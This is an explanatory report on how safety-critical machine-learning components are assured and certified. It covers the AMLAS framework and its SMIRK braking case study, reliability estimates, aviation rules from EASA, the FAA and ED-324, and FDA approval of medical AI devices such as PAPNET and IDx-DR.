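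Stage 6 allows for a network that makes mistakes. In one example, a pedestrian detector has to be right in only 80% of frames because the car uses the majority result from several frames. With five frames and independent errors, the majority would be right 94% of the time. But as with the stop signs, the errors may cluster on the same few people, so the real gain could be smaller.

### From a braking hazard to a measurable requirement

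The guidance follows a pedestrian detector through the first two stages. It starts from a requirement and takes the hazard behind it for granted, so the first step here is an addition:

1. **Hazard:** the car does not brake for a pedestrian at a crossing.
2. **Requirement on the component:** when the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or close to it, in their correct positions.
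3. **Requirement on the model's output:** the box that the model draws around a pedestrian must be no more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole person.
4. **Performance and robustness:** the model must place the pedestrian within 5 pixels of the true position and detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93. It must do so in all the lighting conditions that the car will meet and whatever the person's pose.

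A tester can check the last step, but a safety engineer also needs to know what it means on the road. For a camera with 752 pixels across a 45° field of view, 5 pixels correspond to about 28 cm at 50 metres, which seems precise enough to tell whether someone is on the crossing. The 0.93 is harder to defend, because Hawkins and colleagues offer it as an illustration and do not derive it from a tolerable number of accidents.

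### SMIRK, a complete public example

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues applied all six stages of AMLAS to an emergency-braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. Their two-year project involved the Swedish research institute RISE and several companies. They published the code, the data and the whole safety case, and believed theirs was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by anyone other than its developers.

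SMIRK's radar detects objects that the car would hit within four seconds. When it detects one, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A "safety cage" then checks whether the image resembles the training data. The cage contains an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them. It rebuilds familiar images well, so a large error in the rebuilt image suggests that the object is unfamiliar. The car brakes only if the network finds a pedestrian and the cage accepts the image.

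The hazard analysis identified two dangers. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, although the driver could still brake. It might also brake for something harmless, which the driver could not counteract. To keep the project manageable, the team restricted the operating domain to a rural road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

The team generated 185 GB of simulated data. Eight human figures crossed the road or moved along it in 4,928 scenarios, and five simple shapes, such as cubes and cones, crossed it in another 100. Each figure and shape appeared in only one of the three datasets. Engineers from a company that had not developed the model then tested it on 208,884 verification images.

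| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone produced too many false detections. The cage cut them from 330 to 23 and rejected every simple shape. But the system is designed to keep driving when it encounters an unfamiliar object, so the cage also raised the number of missed pedestrians within 80 metres from 210 to 2,972.

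Borg and colleagues concluded that the model met all its requirements. But the requirement in the last row, as written, allows the model to miss a pedestrian more than once in at most 1% of five-frame sequences. Their results table uses a limit of 3%, and the model's 2.3% passes only under that limit.

Many of the detections counted as false were of real people. The team counted a detection as correct only if the predicted box and the true box overlapped by at least half of their combined area. If a model detected a distant child but placed the box inaccurately, the detection could count as false, even though braking would be the right response. Newcomers to the project found this confusing, and the team recommends training staff in what the measurements mean.

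To test the whole system, the team picked 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations, so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. It did not brake in any of 13 scenarios with simple shapes. Repeating the scenarios with small random changes also gave satisfactory results.

The team acknowledged several gaps. The simulated world contained only what someone had added, so the network was exposed to very few kinds of harmless object. All the pedestrians had the same radar signature, and all the shapes shared a simpler one. The autoencoder was so unreliable at close range that the team switched it off for objects within 10 metres. Nobody had systematically analysed which parts of the argument would hold for a real car, and the team warned against ever putting SMIRK in one. The companies were so worried about liability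 that the project largely removed the record of who had contributed what, which makes the evidence harder to trace.

### How often will it fail?

SMIRK's test results do not show how often it would fail in use, because that depends on how often each situation occurs. AMLAS makes the difference larger by filling the verification data with difficult cases. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, proposed a way to include this information. They divide all possible inputs into regions and calculate:

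λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + Op₃λ₃ + …

Here λ is the probability that the network misclassifies the next input, Opᵢ is the probability that the input falls in region i, and λᵢ is the probability that the network misclassifies an input in that region. The values of Opᵢ make up the operational profile, which describes how people will use the system. Developers of driverless taxis use a sum of the same form to calculate a crash rate from scenarios.

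Suppose that a pedestrian detector meets three kinds of weather.

| Weather | Share of inputs | Failure probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Rain | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.0009 |
| Fog | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.0020 |
| **Total** | **1.00** | | **0.0038** |

Fog accounts for 1% of the inputs and 53% of the failures. Halving the failure probability in fog would therefore help slightly more than eliminating every failure in clear weather. The result also depends on where the car drives. If the same car moved to a coast where fog made up 5% of its driving and clear weather 86%, the total failure probability would triple to about 0.012 with no change to the network.

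Dong and colleagues use far smaller regions than these, each small enough that every input in it should have the same correct answer. They estimate how often inputs fall in each region by placing a bump over each recorded input, as Aston's novelty detector did. They then feed the network random inputs from the region and count the errors. Engineers can put the resulting probability into a fault tree, alongside the failure rates of ordinary parts.

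The method depends on knowing the correct answer in each region, and most regions contain no recorded data. For these, Dong and colleagues count the network's most frequent answer as correct. If the network is wrong about a whole region, the calculation therefore treats it as almost perfect there. This may be one reason the estimates were below the ordinary test error in all three of their simplest examples. In one, the estimate was 0.49% and the test error was 1.8%.

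Images have too many regions to check, so Dong and colleagues compress each image into a smaller set of features and check only a sample of regions. They also acknowledge that the data may not reflect real use, since developers often collect equal numbers of each kind of example. In the weather example, equal shares would put the total at 0.07, about 18 times too high. The formula is sound, but its inputs are still rough estimates for a camera network.

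### Confirmation bias and Assurance 2.0

A safety case begins with the claim that a system is safe, and its writers then look for support. This makes them prone to confirmation bias, which means noticing evidence that agrees with the claim and explaining away the rest. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, later argued that engineers should instead try to show that a system is unsafe.

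AMLAS offers some protection, because independent testers try to make the model fail. But its argument patterns contain only positive claims, such as "the data is sufficient", and have no place to record an unresolved doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0, first set out in 2020, adds a place for these doubts, called defeaters. A defeater is a reason why a claim or a step in the argument might be wrong, and someone has to investigate it. If the evidence refutes the doubt, the doubt and its refutation stay in the safety case for reviewers to see. If the doubt turns out to be right, the developers must change the system or weaken the claim, unless they can justify accepting the remaining risk.

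SMIRK's published results show how this could help. One of its requirements is to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance. A possible defeater is that the safety cage rejects people who look different from those in the training data. The verification data contained a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. Adding the cage raised the number of missed images of the businesswoman from 74 to 87, and of the construction worker from 54 to 2,600, almost 4% of the images of him. Once the cage has rejected an object, SMIRK ignores it for the rest of the encounter, so a single wrong rejection could be enough for the vehicle to hit a pedestrian. The project's log of known errors mentions distant children but not construction workers.

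Another defeater concerns the braking. In one of the two collisions, the car slowed from 11 m/s to 3.1 m/s within about 15 metres, an average deceleration of roughly 3.7 m/s². In the other, a woman ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car, which started at 16 m/s, hit her about a second later at 15.99 m/s. Braking at 3.7 m/s² for that second would have slowed it by almost 4 m/s. SMIRK recorded no delay in braking, but it measured the delay from the radar's first warning, so a late warning would not have shown up. An assessor would want to know why the car barely slowed.

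Assurance 2.0 also requires developers to consider how well evidence distinguishes a claim from its opposite. Suppose a system that never brakes for harmless objects would pass SMIRK's test with simple shapes 99% of the time. A system that wrongly brakes for road signs might still pass 90% of the time, because cubes and cones look nothing like road signs. A pass would then raise an assessor's confidence in the system only from 50% to 52%. If the first system passed a test with realistic signs 95% of the time and the second passed it 5% of the time, a pass would raise that confidence from 50% to 95%.

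Using defeaters still requires judgement. The people who wrote the argument may also write the defeaters, and overlook the same things in both. Somebody has to decide when to stop looking for doubts, and the work adds to an already large safety case. Even SMIRK's safety case, which covers only one pedestrian on an empty road in good weather, has 34 separate items. The approach is likely to work best when outsiders raise the doubts, which requires developers to publish their evidence, as the SMIRK team did.

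### Revisions and applications, 2025–2026

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) revises AMLAS and illustrates it with the stop-sign detector that Hawkins also used for ISO/PAS 8800. The main change is to deployment, where developers now log their assumptions about the hardware, software and surroundings, and check them before and after release. For example, if a team trains a model with one software library but runs it in the car with a lighter one that stores the weights less precisely, the team has to repeat the verification tests on the car's hardware.

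Monitoring continues throughout the system's life and covers the requirements as well as the model. For example, during the deployment of a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer, the people applying AMLAS discovered a hazard that the original analysis had missed. The system could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. They had to return to the hazard analysis, even though the model's answer was correct by the usual measure.

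Researchers have also applied AMLAS to a wildfire alert system and to the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis. The hardest part for the AI Clinician was defining unsafe treatment, which doctors, developers and safety engineers had to do together. Paterson and colleagues list some basic questions as still open, including how to set precise measures for safety requirements and how to justify the requirements on data. Choosing the 0.93 in the pedestrian example raises the first question.

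The AI Clinician learned through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and receives rewards for good results. AMLAS was not designed mainly for this kind of learning, and *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it into AMLAS-RL. In defence, UDT's *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (2026) announces a talk by a Thales engineer on aligning the assurance of naval camera systems with AMLAS. The framework in the talk requires stricter assurance when people supervise the system less closely.

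*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) covers vision-language-action models, which combine camera images with language to decide how to drive. AMLAS is harder to apply to these models, for much the same reason that Salay and colleagues advised against end-to-end networks. One model does most of the driving task, so engineers have no separate component that they could give a narrow requirement. York's researchers have since begun to address general-purpose AI, where even the task is not fixed in advance.

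## Aviation's rules for learned components, 2020–2026

AMLAS shows developers how to argue that a learned component is safe, but anyone who wants to put one in an aircraft also has to convince a regulator. In 2020 neither the FAA nor the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had an agreed way to judge one. EASA began by writing guidance for all applicants, while the FAA preferred to work through a real product and draw general lessons from it. Both have so far concentrated on models that are fixed before they enter service and on functions whose failure is unlikely to kill anyone.

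### EASA's 2020 roadmap

EASA published its first AI roadmap in February 2020. Based on manufacturers' plans, EASA (2020) expected the first approvals of systems that assist pilots in 2025, airliners with a single pilot in 2030 and airliners that fly themselves from 2035. It sorted AI systems into three levels:

- **Level 1** assists people, for instance by picking out the most important safety notices for a pilot to read before a flight.
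- **Level 2** shares the work with people. The machine might fly the aircraft while the pilot monitors it.
- **Level 3** works without human intervention during the flight.

These levels describe how people and machines divide the work and are separate from the integrity levels A to D. A Level 1 system could still need a strict integrity level if the pilot had no way to notice bad advice.

EASA thought it could keep its existing rules for judging the safety of a whole aircraft system. The gap was in how developers show that an individual component meets its requirements. EASA proposed to fill this gap with learning assurance, in which developers plan and produce evidence that they have found and corrected errors in the data and training, and that the trained model performs well enough, generalises and is robust.

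The roadmap also allowed for cases where this evidence is incomplete. Engineers could examine which features a network relies on. EASA's example was a network that told wolves from dogs partly by the snow in the background. Engineers could also monitor the network's output and switch to a conventional backup, as NASA had done on the F-15. But the F-15's network learned during operation, which EASA considered incompatible with existing certification.

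### The W-shaped process

EASA worked out the details of learning assurance with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops camera-based systems for aircraft. Their first joint study, published in March 2020, used a network that finds runways as its example and proposed a W-shaped process, which EASA called a key enabler for certifying machine learning. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) reports on a second study, carried out in 2020 and 2021, on moving a network from the computers that train it to the aircraft's computer.

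The FAA then ran a project with Daedalean to try the process on the company's landing system. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the system. One network finds runways in a camera image, and another measures the outline of the runway the pilot selected. Conventional software then calculates the aircraft's position relative to that runway. The system gives guidance only between 2 and 0.3 nautical miles from a hard-surface runway, in daylight, with visibility of at least 4 km.

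The W adds a second V, for data and training, to the conventional one, and is unrelated to York's W-shaped lifecycle. The work proceeds roughly as follows:

1. **Requirements.** Engineers decide what the learned component must do and in which conditions. For instance, the landing system must not mistake a taxiway or a closed runway for an open one.
2. **Data management.** The team defines the operating domain precisely and collects three datasets, for training, for comparing candidate models (validation) and for the final test. Ideally, different people build the test set from the requirements alone, which also reveals whether the requirements are clear.
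3. **Learning process management.** Before training, the developers choose the types of network to try, the measures of error and the targets. This stops them from later choosing a measure that flatters the result.
4. **Model training.** They train candidates and compare them on the validation data, without access to the test data.
5. **Learning process verification.** They run the chosen model on the test data and look for patterns in its mistakes.
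6. **Model implementation.** They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer, which usually has different hardware and software. The conversion may store the weights less precisely or remove some of them.
7. **Inference model verification and integration.** They check the converted model's accuracy, speed and use of memory, and work out how its errors affect the software that receives its output.
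8. **Independent data and learning verification.** Reviewers check that the data matched the requirements and that nobody used the test data for training.
9. **Requirements verification.** Engineers return to the conventional V and test the system against its original requirements.

The process can expose gaps that an overall test score would not show. Balduzzi and colleagues divided the aircraft's possible positions into 1,000 cells and found training or validation data in about 700. The empty cells were mostly positions dangerous to fly, such as a steep approach far to one side of the runway. Developers would have to fill these with altered or artificial images, as in Hawkins's stop-sign example. The team also needed more images of bad weather, desert surroundings and runways wider than 50 metres.

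In March 2021 the system flew 18 approaches in Florida with FAA researchers present, including some to runways that were not in its networks' training data. Balduzzi and colleagues report that it performed well and that they understood its failures. Even if all 18 approaches had succeeded, they would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that the system fails on at most about one approach in six.

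### The generalisation bound

A network could memorise its training images, score perfectly on them and fail on every new runway. In its first draft guidance, quoted in Aviation Today (2021), EASA described guaranteeing adequate performance on unseen data as the main challenge. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA therefore asks developers for a generalisation bound, a limit on how far the network's true performance can differ from its measured performance.

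The simplest bound comes from testing. Suppose that developers run a finished network on m images and record the share it gets wrong. If the images are independent of one another and come from the same conditions as those in service, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality applies:

P(|true error rate − measured error rate| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²)

To find the gap ε for a chosen risk δ of being wrong, set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve:

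ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2m)

For 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, this gives a gap of √(3.69/20,000) = 0.0136, or 1.4 percentage points. A network that got 0.5% of the test images wrong could have a true error rate of almost 1.9%. Halving the gap takes four times as many images.

| Independent test images | Largest gap, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.3 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | 0.43 |
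| 1,000,000 | 0.14 |

Reducing the gap to one in 100,000 would take about 18 billion images. A camera recording six images a second would need 97 years to collect them.

The bound is loose partly because it must hold for any network, including one that is wrong half the time. Calculations designed for rare errors give tighter limits. If the network makes no mistakes on 10,000 images, the formula for failure-free tests puts its error rate below 3/10,000, or 0.03%. If it makes ten mistakes, the limit is about 0.17%. These limits are still far too high for a strict target, and they depend on the same assumptions about the images.

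Independence is hard to achieve because consecutive images from one approach look almost identical. Balduzzi and colleagues estimated that collecting a million images would take 46 hours of flying with a runway in view, and that 20 people would need about six weeks to label them. If an approach lasts 90 seconds, 46 hours contain 1,840 approaches. In the worst case, the network gets either every image in an approach right or every one wrong. The developers then have 1,840 independent samples instead of a million, and the gap grows from 0.14 to 3.2 percentage points.

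The bound also assumes that the developers did not use the test images to choose the network. If they try 100 networks on the same 10,000 images and keep the best, its score is probably partly due to luck. For the bound to hold for all 100 networks, they must divide δ by 100, which widens the gap from 1.4 to 2.0 percentage points. Keeping the test data away from the people who train the network avoids this problem.

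### When the bound is too loose

Another family of bounds uses the training data and the network's complexity instead of test images. For deep networks, the classical versions usually guarantee nothing, because a network with more weights than training examples could in principle have memorised them all. Balduzzi and colleagues cite a newer method that guaranteed an accuracy of just over 5% for an image network whose measured accuracy was 65%. They suggest using such methods to check whether a network is too complex for its data, and using tests to measure its performance.

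For the landing system, the team obtained a tighter result by making stronger assumptions. The network estimates six quantities that describe the runway's outline and gives an error bar for each. The team divided each error by its error bar and assumed the results follow a bell curve. With a million independent images, they could estimate the average of these scaled errors to within about 0.03, with a one in 10 million chance that any of the calculated limits is wrong.

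Daedalean had no test set of that size. Balduzzi and colleagues assumed that such a set would give the same results as their validation data, and they called this assumption optimistic. The network was also consistently wrong on one runway, probably because it had seen too little similar data in training, and they left that runway out. The calculation therefore demonstrates the method but provides little evidence of the system's reliability.

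A tight limit on the average error also does not rule out a rare, very large error that could put an aircraft beside the runway. The scaled errors departed from the bell curve mainly at the extremes, where the error bars in the Aston guidelines were also weakest.

The rest of the system can compensate for some of the network's mistakes. The landing system's tracking software combines estimates over time, so a single bad image has little effect. But the error on the runway that the team left out was constant, so averaging could not have removed it, and it would have shifted the calculated glide path up or down. Another part of the system checks for images unlike the training data, as the Aston guidelines had recommended.

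Engineers can also look for evidence that the network has learned the right thing. Daedalean's engineers made heat maps showing which parts of each image most influenced the result, to see how much the network relied on the runway itself. Balduzzi and colleagues caution that such maps cannot provide certainty about new images. Formal proofs can guarantee robustness, but usually only for small changes to particular images.

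EASA has funded research on practical ways to demonstrate generalisation. Meanwhile, Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it will initially accept only components trained offline on labelled examples, and none at integrity level A or B. A network used in a display to help a pilot who can see the runway might qualify, but an autopilot that depended on the same network to land would probably need level A or B.

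### The FAA and the cruise-level adviser

The FAA held technical meetings with industry in 2022 and 2023 and published its own roadmap in 2024. The roadmap tells applicants to use existing safety processes unless these are clearly inadequate, and to start with functions that can do little harm. It also separates "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and limits the first approvals to learned models. It warns against treating AI as if it were a person, because responsibility must stay with the designers.

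According to the FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning, assuring the safety of machine-learning systems cannot rely on traditional design assurance. Where existing processes are not enough, the FAA handles each project with an issue paper, a document in which it and the applicant settle how to show that an unusual design meets the rules.

Collins Aerospace used this route for a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The company wanted to replace a slow algorithm with a small neural network. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the process:

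1. Collins and the FAA chose a function at level D, the lowest in the table of severities, because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.
2. Collins submitted a paper describing the network and its operating domain, the training data and method, and the test results.
3. The two sides agreed how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules.
4. The FAA approved an issue paper recording the agreement, which applies to several of its equipment standards.

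Collins got no reduction in rigour on the grounds that the network was only one part of a larger program.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom (Cofer) works for Collins, present the case as proof that existing processes can certify a neural network. That claim is a little stronger than the evidence, because an issue paper settles what an applicant must show, and approval of the finished equipment is a later step. The function was also easy to test. At level D, the tolerated failure rate is about one in 1,000 hours, which developers can realistically test. And where a network replaces an algorithm, engineers can usually run the algorithm to get the right answer for any test case, as researchers did with the ACAS Xu table, whereas no algorithm gives the right answer for every photograph of a runway.

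The FAA still learned from the case what a real applicant could supply, experience that EASA's early guidance lacked. But the agreement covers only one function, so the developer of a runway detector, for example, learns little about what the FAA would accept. Under EASA's approach, all applicants know what to expect, but EASA had to write much of the guidance before anyone had certified such a system.

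In practice, the two routes overlap. EASA reported in its second roadmap, from May 2023, that certification projects were already applying its guidance through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a design that the normal rules do not cover. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority has also drawn up a special condition because, according to its *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems*, current specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover machine learning.

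Manufacturers want the regulators to agree on one process. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who all work for manufacturers, warn that certifying a component twice could make machine learning too expensive to use in aircraft. They recommend that the regulators accept each other's findings, run joint pilot projects and publish more of what they expect for common uses.

### ED-324 and the FAA's objection

A joint standard could provide that single process. For conventional aircraft software, both regulators accept DO-178C, which an international committee wrote. In 2019 SAE and EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, formed a committee to write an equivalent standard for machine learning. EUROCAE calls the draft ED-324, and SAE calls it ARP6983.

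*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE to an FAA meeting, sets out the scope of the standard's first edition. That edition covers fixed models trained offline on labelled examples. It applies to aircraft with or without a crew and to air traffic management, but only up to integrity level C or its equivalent on the ground, which excludes any function that the hazard analysis assigns to level A or B. The committee also left out information security and human factors, and plans to add techniques such as reinforcement learning in a second edition.

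The draft follows a W-shaped process much like EASA's. It treats a model and the software that prepares its data as a single unit, placed between the system requirements and the existing standards for software and hardware. Developers must show that the model still performs as well after they move it to the aircraft's computer. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that developers cannot show this by testing individual software or hardware parts, so they have to check it once the parts are together.

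The FAA objects that the draft focuses too much on how developers make a model and too little on evaluating the finished one. It wants applicants to set requirements for six measurable properties and show that the deployed system meets them. The table applies the six properties to a cruise-level adviser as an example.

| Property | A question it might raise |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely do the recommended altitudes match the correct ones in the data? |
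| Behaviour | What does the model recommend inside its operating domain, and what outside it? |
| Expected error | How large are its errors likely to be on new flights? |
| Confidence | How strong is the statistical evidence that a recommendation is good? |
| Sensitivity | Could a slightly different wind forecast change the recommendation by thousands of feet? |
| Data completeness | Does the data cover the full range of valid aircraft weights and temperatures? |

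Kurd and Kelly had made a similar objection in 2003. Two developers could follow the same process and produce models of very different quality, so a regulator has good reason to ask for measurements of the actual model.

The committee partly answers this in its presentation, which describes the draft as "performance-based". The performance requirements come from the system in which the model will work, and the process includes tests of the trained model. Much of the dispute is therefore about emphasis. The generalisation bound limits the expected error on new flights, but when targets are strict, no realistic number of tests can estimate that error precisely enough. Regulators then need process evidence, which gives them some reason to trust the data and the training. The committee has not yet agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

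EASA, by contrast, wants the draft standard to keep covering both aircraft and air traffic management, to follow a model from start to finish, and to reflect experience from a wide range of projects. It also needs the standard soon enough to support its own new rules.

### The rules in late 2026

The standard's publication date has slipped repeatedly. In 2021 Balduzzi and colleagues expected the committee to publish it by the end of 2022. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments, and that August the committee was aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists ED-324 as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with supporting information, worked examples and a report on reinforcement learning to follow in June 2027.

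EASA's guidance has also taken longer than planned, apart from the part for Level 1.

| Document | Original date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| EASA guidance for Level 1 | 2021 | Published in December 2021 |
| EASA guidance for Level 2 | 2022 | Published in March 2024 |
| EASA guidance for Level 3 | 2024 | Draft published in June 2026 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | 2022 | Still a draft, due on 31 December 2026 |

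EASA (2026) accepted comments on the June 2026 draft, Concept Paper Proposed Issue 03, until 12 August. Besides Level 3, the draft adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which includes the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s. It also considers operations in which the human user is remote or absent. It remains guidance, so it does not by itself permit an airline to fly such a system.

EASA is developing binding rules separately. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes as the agency's first regulatory proposal on AI. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI at Levels 1 and 2. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to particular parts of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The terms of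 reference in EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* list 17 regulations and sets of rules to amend, in areas including aircraft design, pilot licensing and ground handling.

EASA is writing these rules because of the EU AI Act, a general law that sorts AI systems by risk. The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks, control data quality, keep records, allow human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. It affects aircraft indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation law so that future aviation rules must take these requirements into account. EASA's proposal translates them into aviation terms.

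The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Under the original timetable, its requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products were to apply from August 2027. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed postponing that date to August 2028 at the latest, and also proposed changes to the aviation law. The Act's requirements apply to aircraft developers through EASA's own rules, so the date those rules take effect matters more to them.

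In June 2026, the US FAA published a research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*. It covers work from September 2021 to September 2024, so it does not consider the latest drafts. It examines current testing methods, monitors that watch a system in flight, and plans for how the aircraft should respond if that system fails. It recommends new standards and certification processes specifically for AI. This goes further than the FAA's roadmap, under which applicants should stay within existing processes where possible.

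Bezzecchi and colleagues reported that several manufacturers had applied to EASA and that the first formal approvals were likely by the end of 2025. EASA (2026) listed its recent work on AI in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026. The list contains guidance, proposed rules and research, but no approved product. EASA may have approved one without listing it, but the clearest public example of a regulator accepting a method for certifying a neural network is still the FAA's agreement with Collins on a function that recommends a cruising altitude.

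## Medical devices: approving changes in advance

While aviation regulators were still drafting rules for fixed models, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was approving changes that makers of medical devices had not yet made. It had also authorised far more learned components than any aviation regulator. This is partly because a diagnostic aid can be worth using even if it misses one case in ten, and a clinical trial can measure an error rate that high.

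### PAPNET and the missed smears

A Pap smear is a sample of cells from the cervix. A laboratory worker searches it under a microscope for cancer or the changes that precede it. Sometimes only a few cells on a slide are abnormal. In 1995 laboratories missed abnormal cells about 30% of the time, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Scientists Urge Approval Of Papnet*.

PAPNET used a neural network to pick out the 128 most suspicious images on a slide. A person then looked at the images and decided whether the slide should go back under the microscope. FDA's *Neuromedical Systems, Inc.; Premarket Approval of the PAPNET Testing System* (1996) records that the agency approved PAPNET in November 1995, but only for rechecking smears that a laboratory had already reported as negative, so a patient was no worse off if PAPNET missed something than if it hadn't been used.

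In one test, PAPNET caught 517 of 534 abnormal smears (97%). In *Significant reduction in the rate of false-negative cervical smears*, Koss, Sherman and colleagues used PAPNET to recheck 487 old smears that laboratories had reported as negative, from 228 women who turned out to have cancer or high-grade precancerous changes. They found missed abnormalities in 72 of the women, and precancerous changes in 127 of 9,666 control smears.

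Results in routine smears were less impressive. For *PAPNET-Assisted Rescreening of Cervical Smears* (1998), O'Leary, Tellado and colleagues rechecked 5,478 negative smears from US Air Force clinics. PAPNET sent 29% of them back for review under the microscope, but the expert panel reclassified only six, all as "atypical cells of undetermined significance". At the rate in Koss's control smears, rechecking would have found precancerous changes in about 72. The laboratories and patients differed, so the comparison is rough, but the value of a second check depends on how much the first one missed. Each extra finding cost between $5,825 and $33,781.

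FDA later allowed the maker to claim that PAPNET would find at least 7.1 times more missed abnormalities than rechecking the same number of slides by hand, according to The Gray Sheet's *In Brief*. If rechecking by hand found very few, the number PAPNET found could still be small.

AHRQ's *Evaluation of Cervical Cytology*, a US government evidence review, found that only one of the PAPNET studies meeting its original criteria had checked negative results against a biopsy or a magnified examination of the cervix. Suppose that 100 women have abnormalities, the laboratory finds 70 and PAPNET finds 10 more. If nobody examines the women with negative results, the other 20 cases remain unknown, and the two checks together appear to have found every case. The review also estimated that two-thirds of missed cases occur because the abnormal cells never reach the slide, so no image network could find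 them.

A later randomised trial found PAPNET about as accurate as manual reading, and AAFP's *PAPNET vs. Manual Reading of Pap Smears* advised laboratories to choose between the two based on cost. By then the maker, once valued at $400 million, had gone bankrupt, as In Vivo's *Demise of a Wall Street Star* describes. The approval was withdrawn in 2009.

### IDx-DR's clinical trial

In April 2018, FDA authorised IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. It gives a result without a specialist looking at the images. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018), clinic staff photograph the patient's retinas with a specified camera and upload the images. The software then either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in 12 months. If it wrongly clears a patient, they may go untreated for a year.

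The company tested the device on 900 patients at ten primary care sites, the kind of clinic it was meant for. The Hospitalist reports that it detected 87.4% of the patients who had the disease (its sensitivity) and correctly identified 89.5% of those without the disease as free of it (its specificity). The company had set its targets before the trial, and the University of Iowa (2018) reports that the device exceeded them all.

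Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, a consultancy's summary of the FDA record, lists a sensitivity of 87.69% and a specificity of 90.07% for a later version, based on 850 of the original participants. These percentages correspond to correct results for 171 of 195 people with the disease and 590 of 655 without it. The table applies the percentages to 1,000 patients in two settings.

| Result | As in the trial (23% have the disease) | Clinic where 10% have it |
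|---|---|---|
| Correctly referred | 201 | 88 |
| Unnecessarily referred | 76 | 89 |
| Missed | 28 | 12 |
| Correctly cleared | 694 | 811 |

With the same model, 72% of referrals are correct in the trial population but only half are correct in the second clinic. Even the second figure assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same for the new patients, which they may not if the disease is milder or the photographs are worse.

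### Approval of a fixed model

The FDA normally evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay much the same, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. A manufacturer generally has to file a new submission before changing a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This works reasonably well for a hip implant, but a learned component can improve whenever its manufacturer collects more data. Each significant improvement would need another review, which gives the manufacturer a reason to leave an older, less accurate model in use.

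IDx-DR went through this process when version 2.3 needed its own submission, which FDA cleared in June 2022. Testing the new version on the original trial's participants avoided the cost of a new trial, but it created a risk that developers would fit the system to the test data. AMLAS and EASA try to avoid this risk by keeping test data away from developers.

In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA proposed reviewing planned changes together with the original device. Congress wrote this idea into law in December 2022. Under the U.S. Code, a device maker does not have to file a new submission for a change that is consistent with an approved "predetermined change control plan".

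### The three parts of a change plan

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that such a plan contain three parts. The current version, issued in August 2025, recommends the same three.

**Description of modifications.** The maker lists a limited number of specific changes. These might include retraining the model on new data, supporting another camera, or improving performance for a group of patients for whom there was too little data before. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device and whether every hospital will get the same version.

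**Modification protocol.** This describes how the maker will carry out and test each change:

1. *Data management:* how it will collect and label new data, and keep the test data separate. Test data should generally come from different hospitals than the training data.
2. *Retraining:* which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining, such as a certain quantity of new data.
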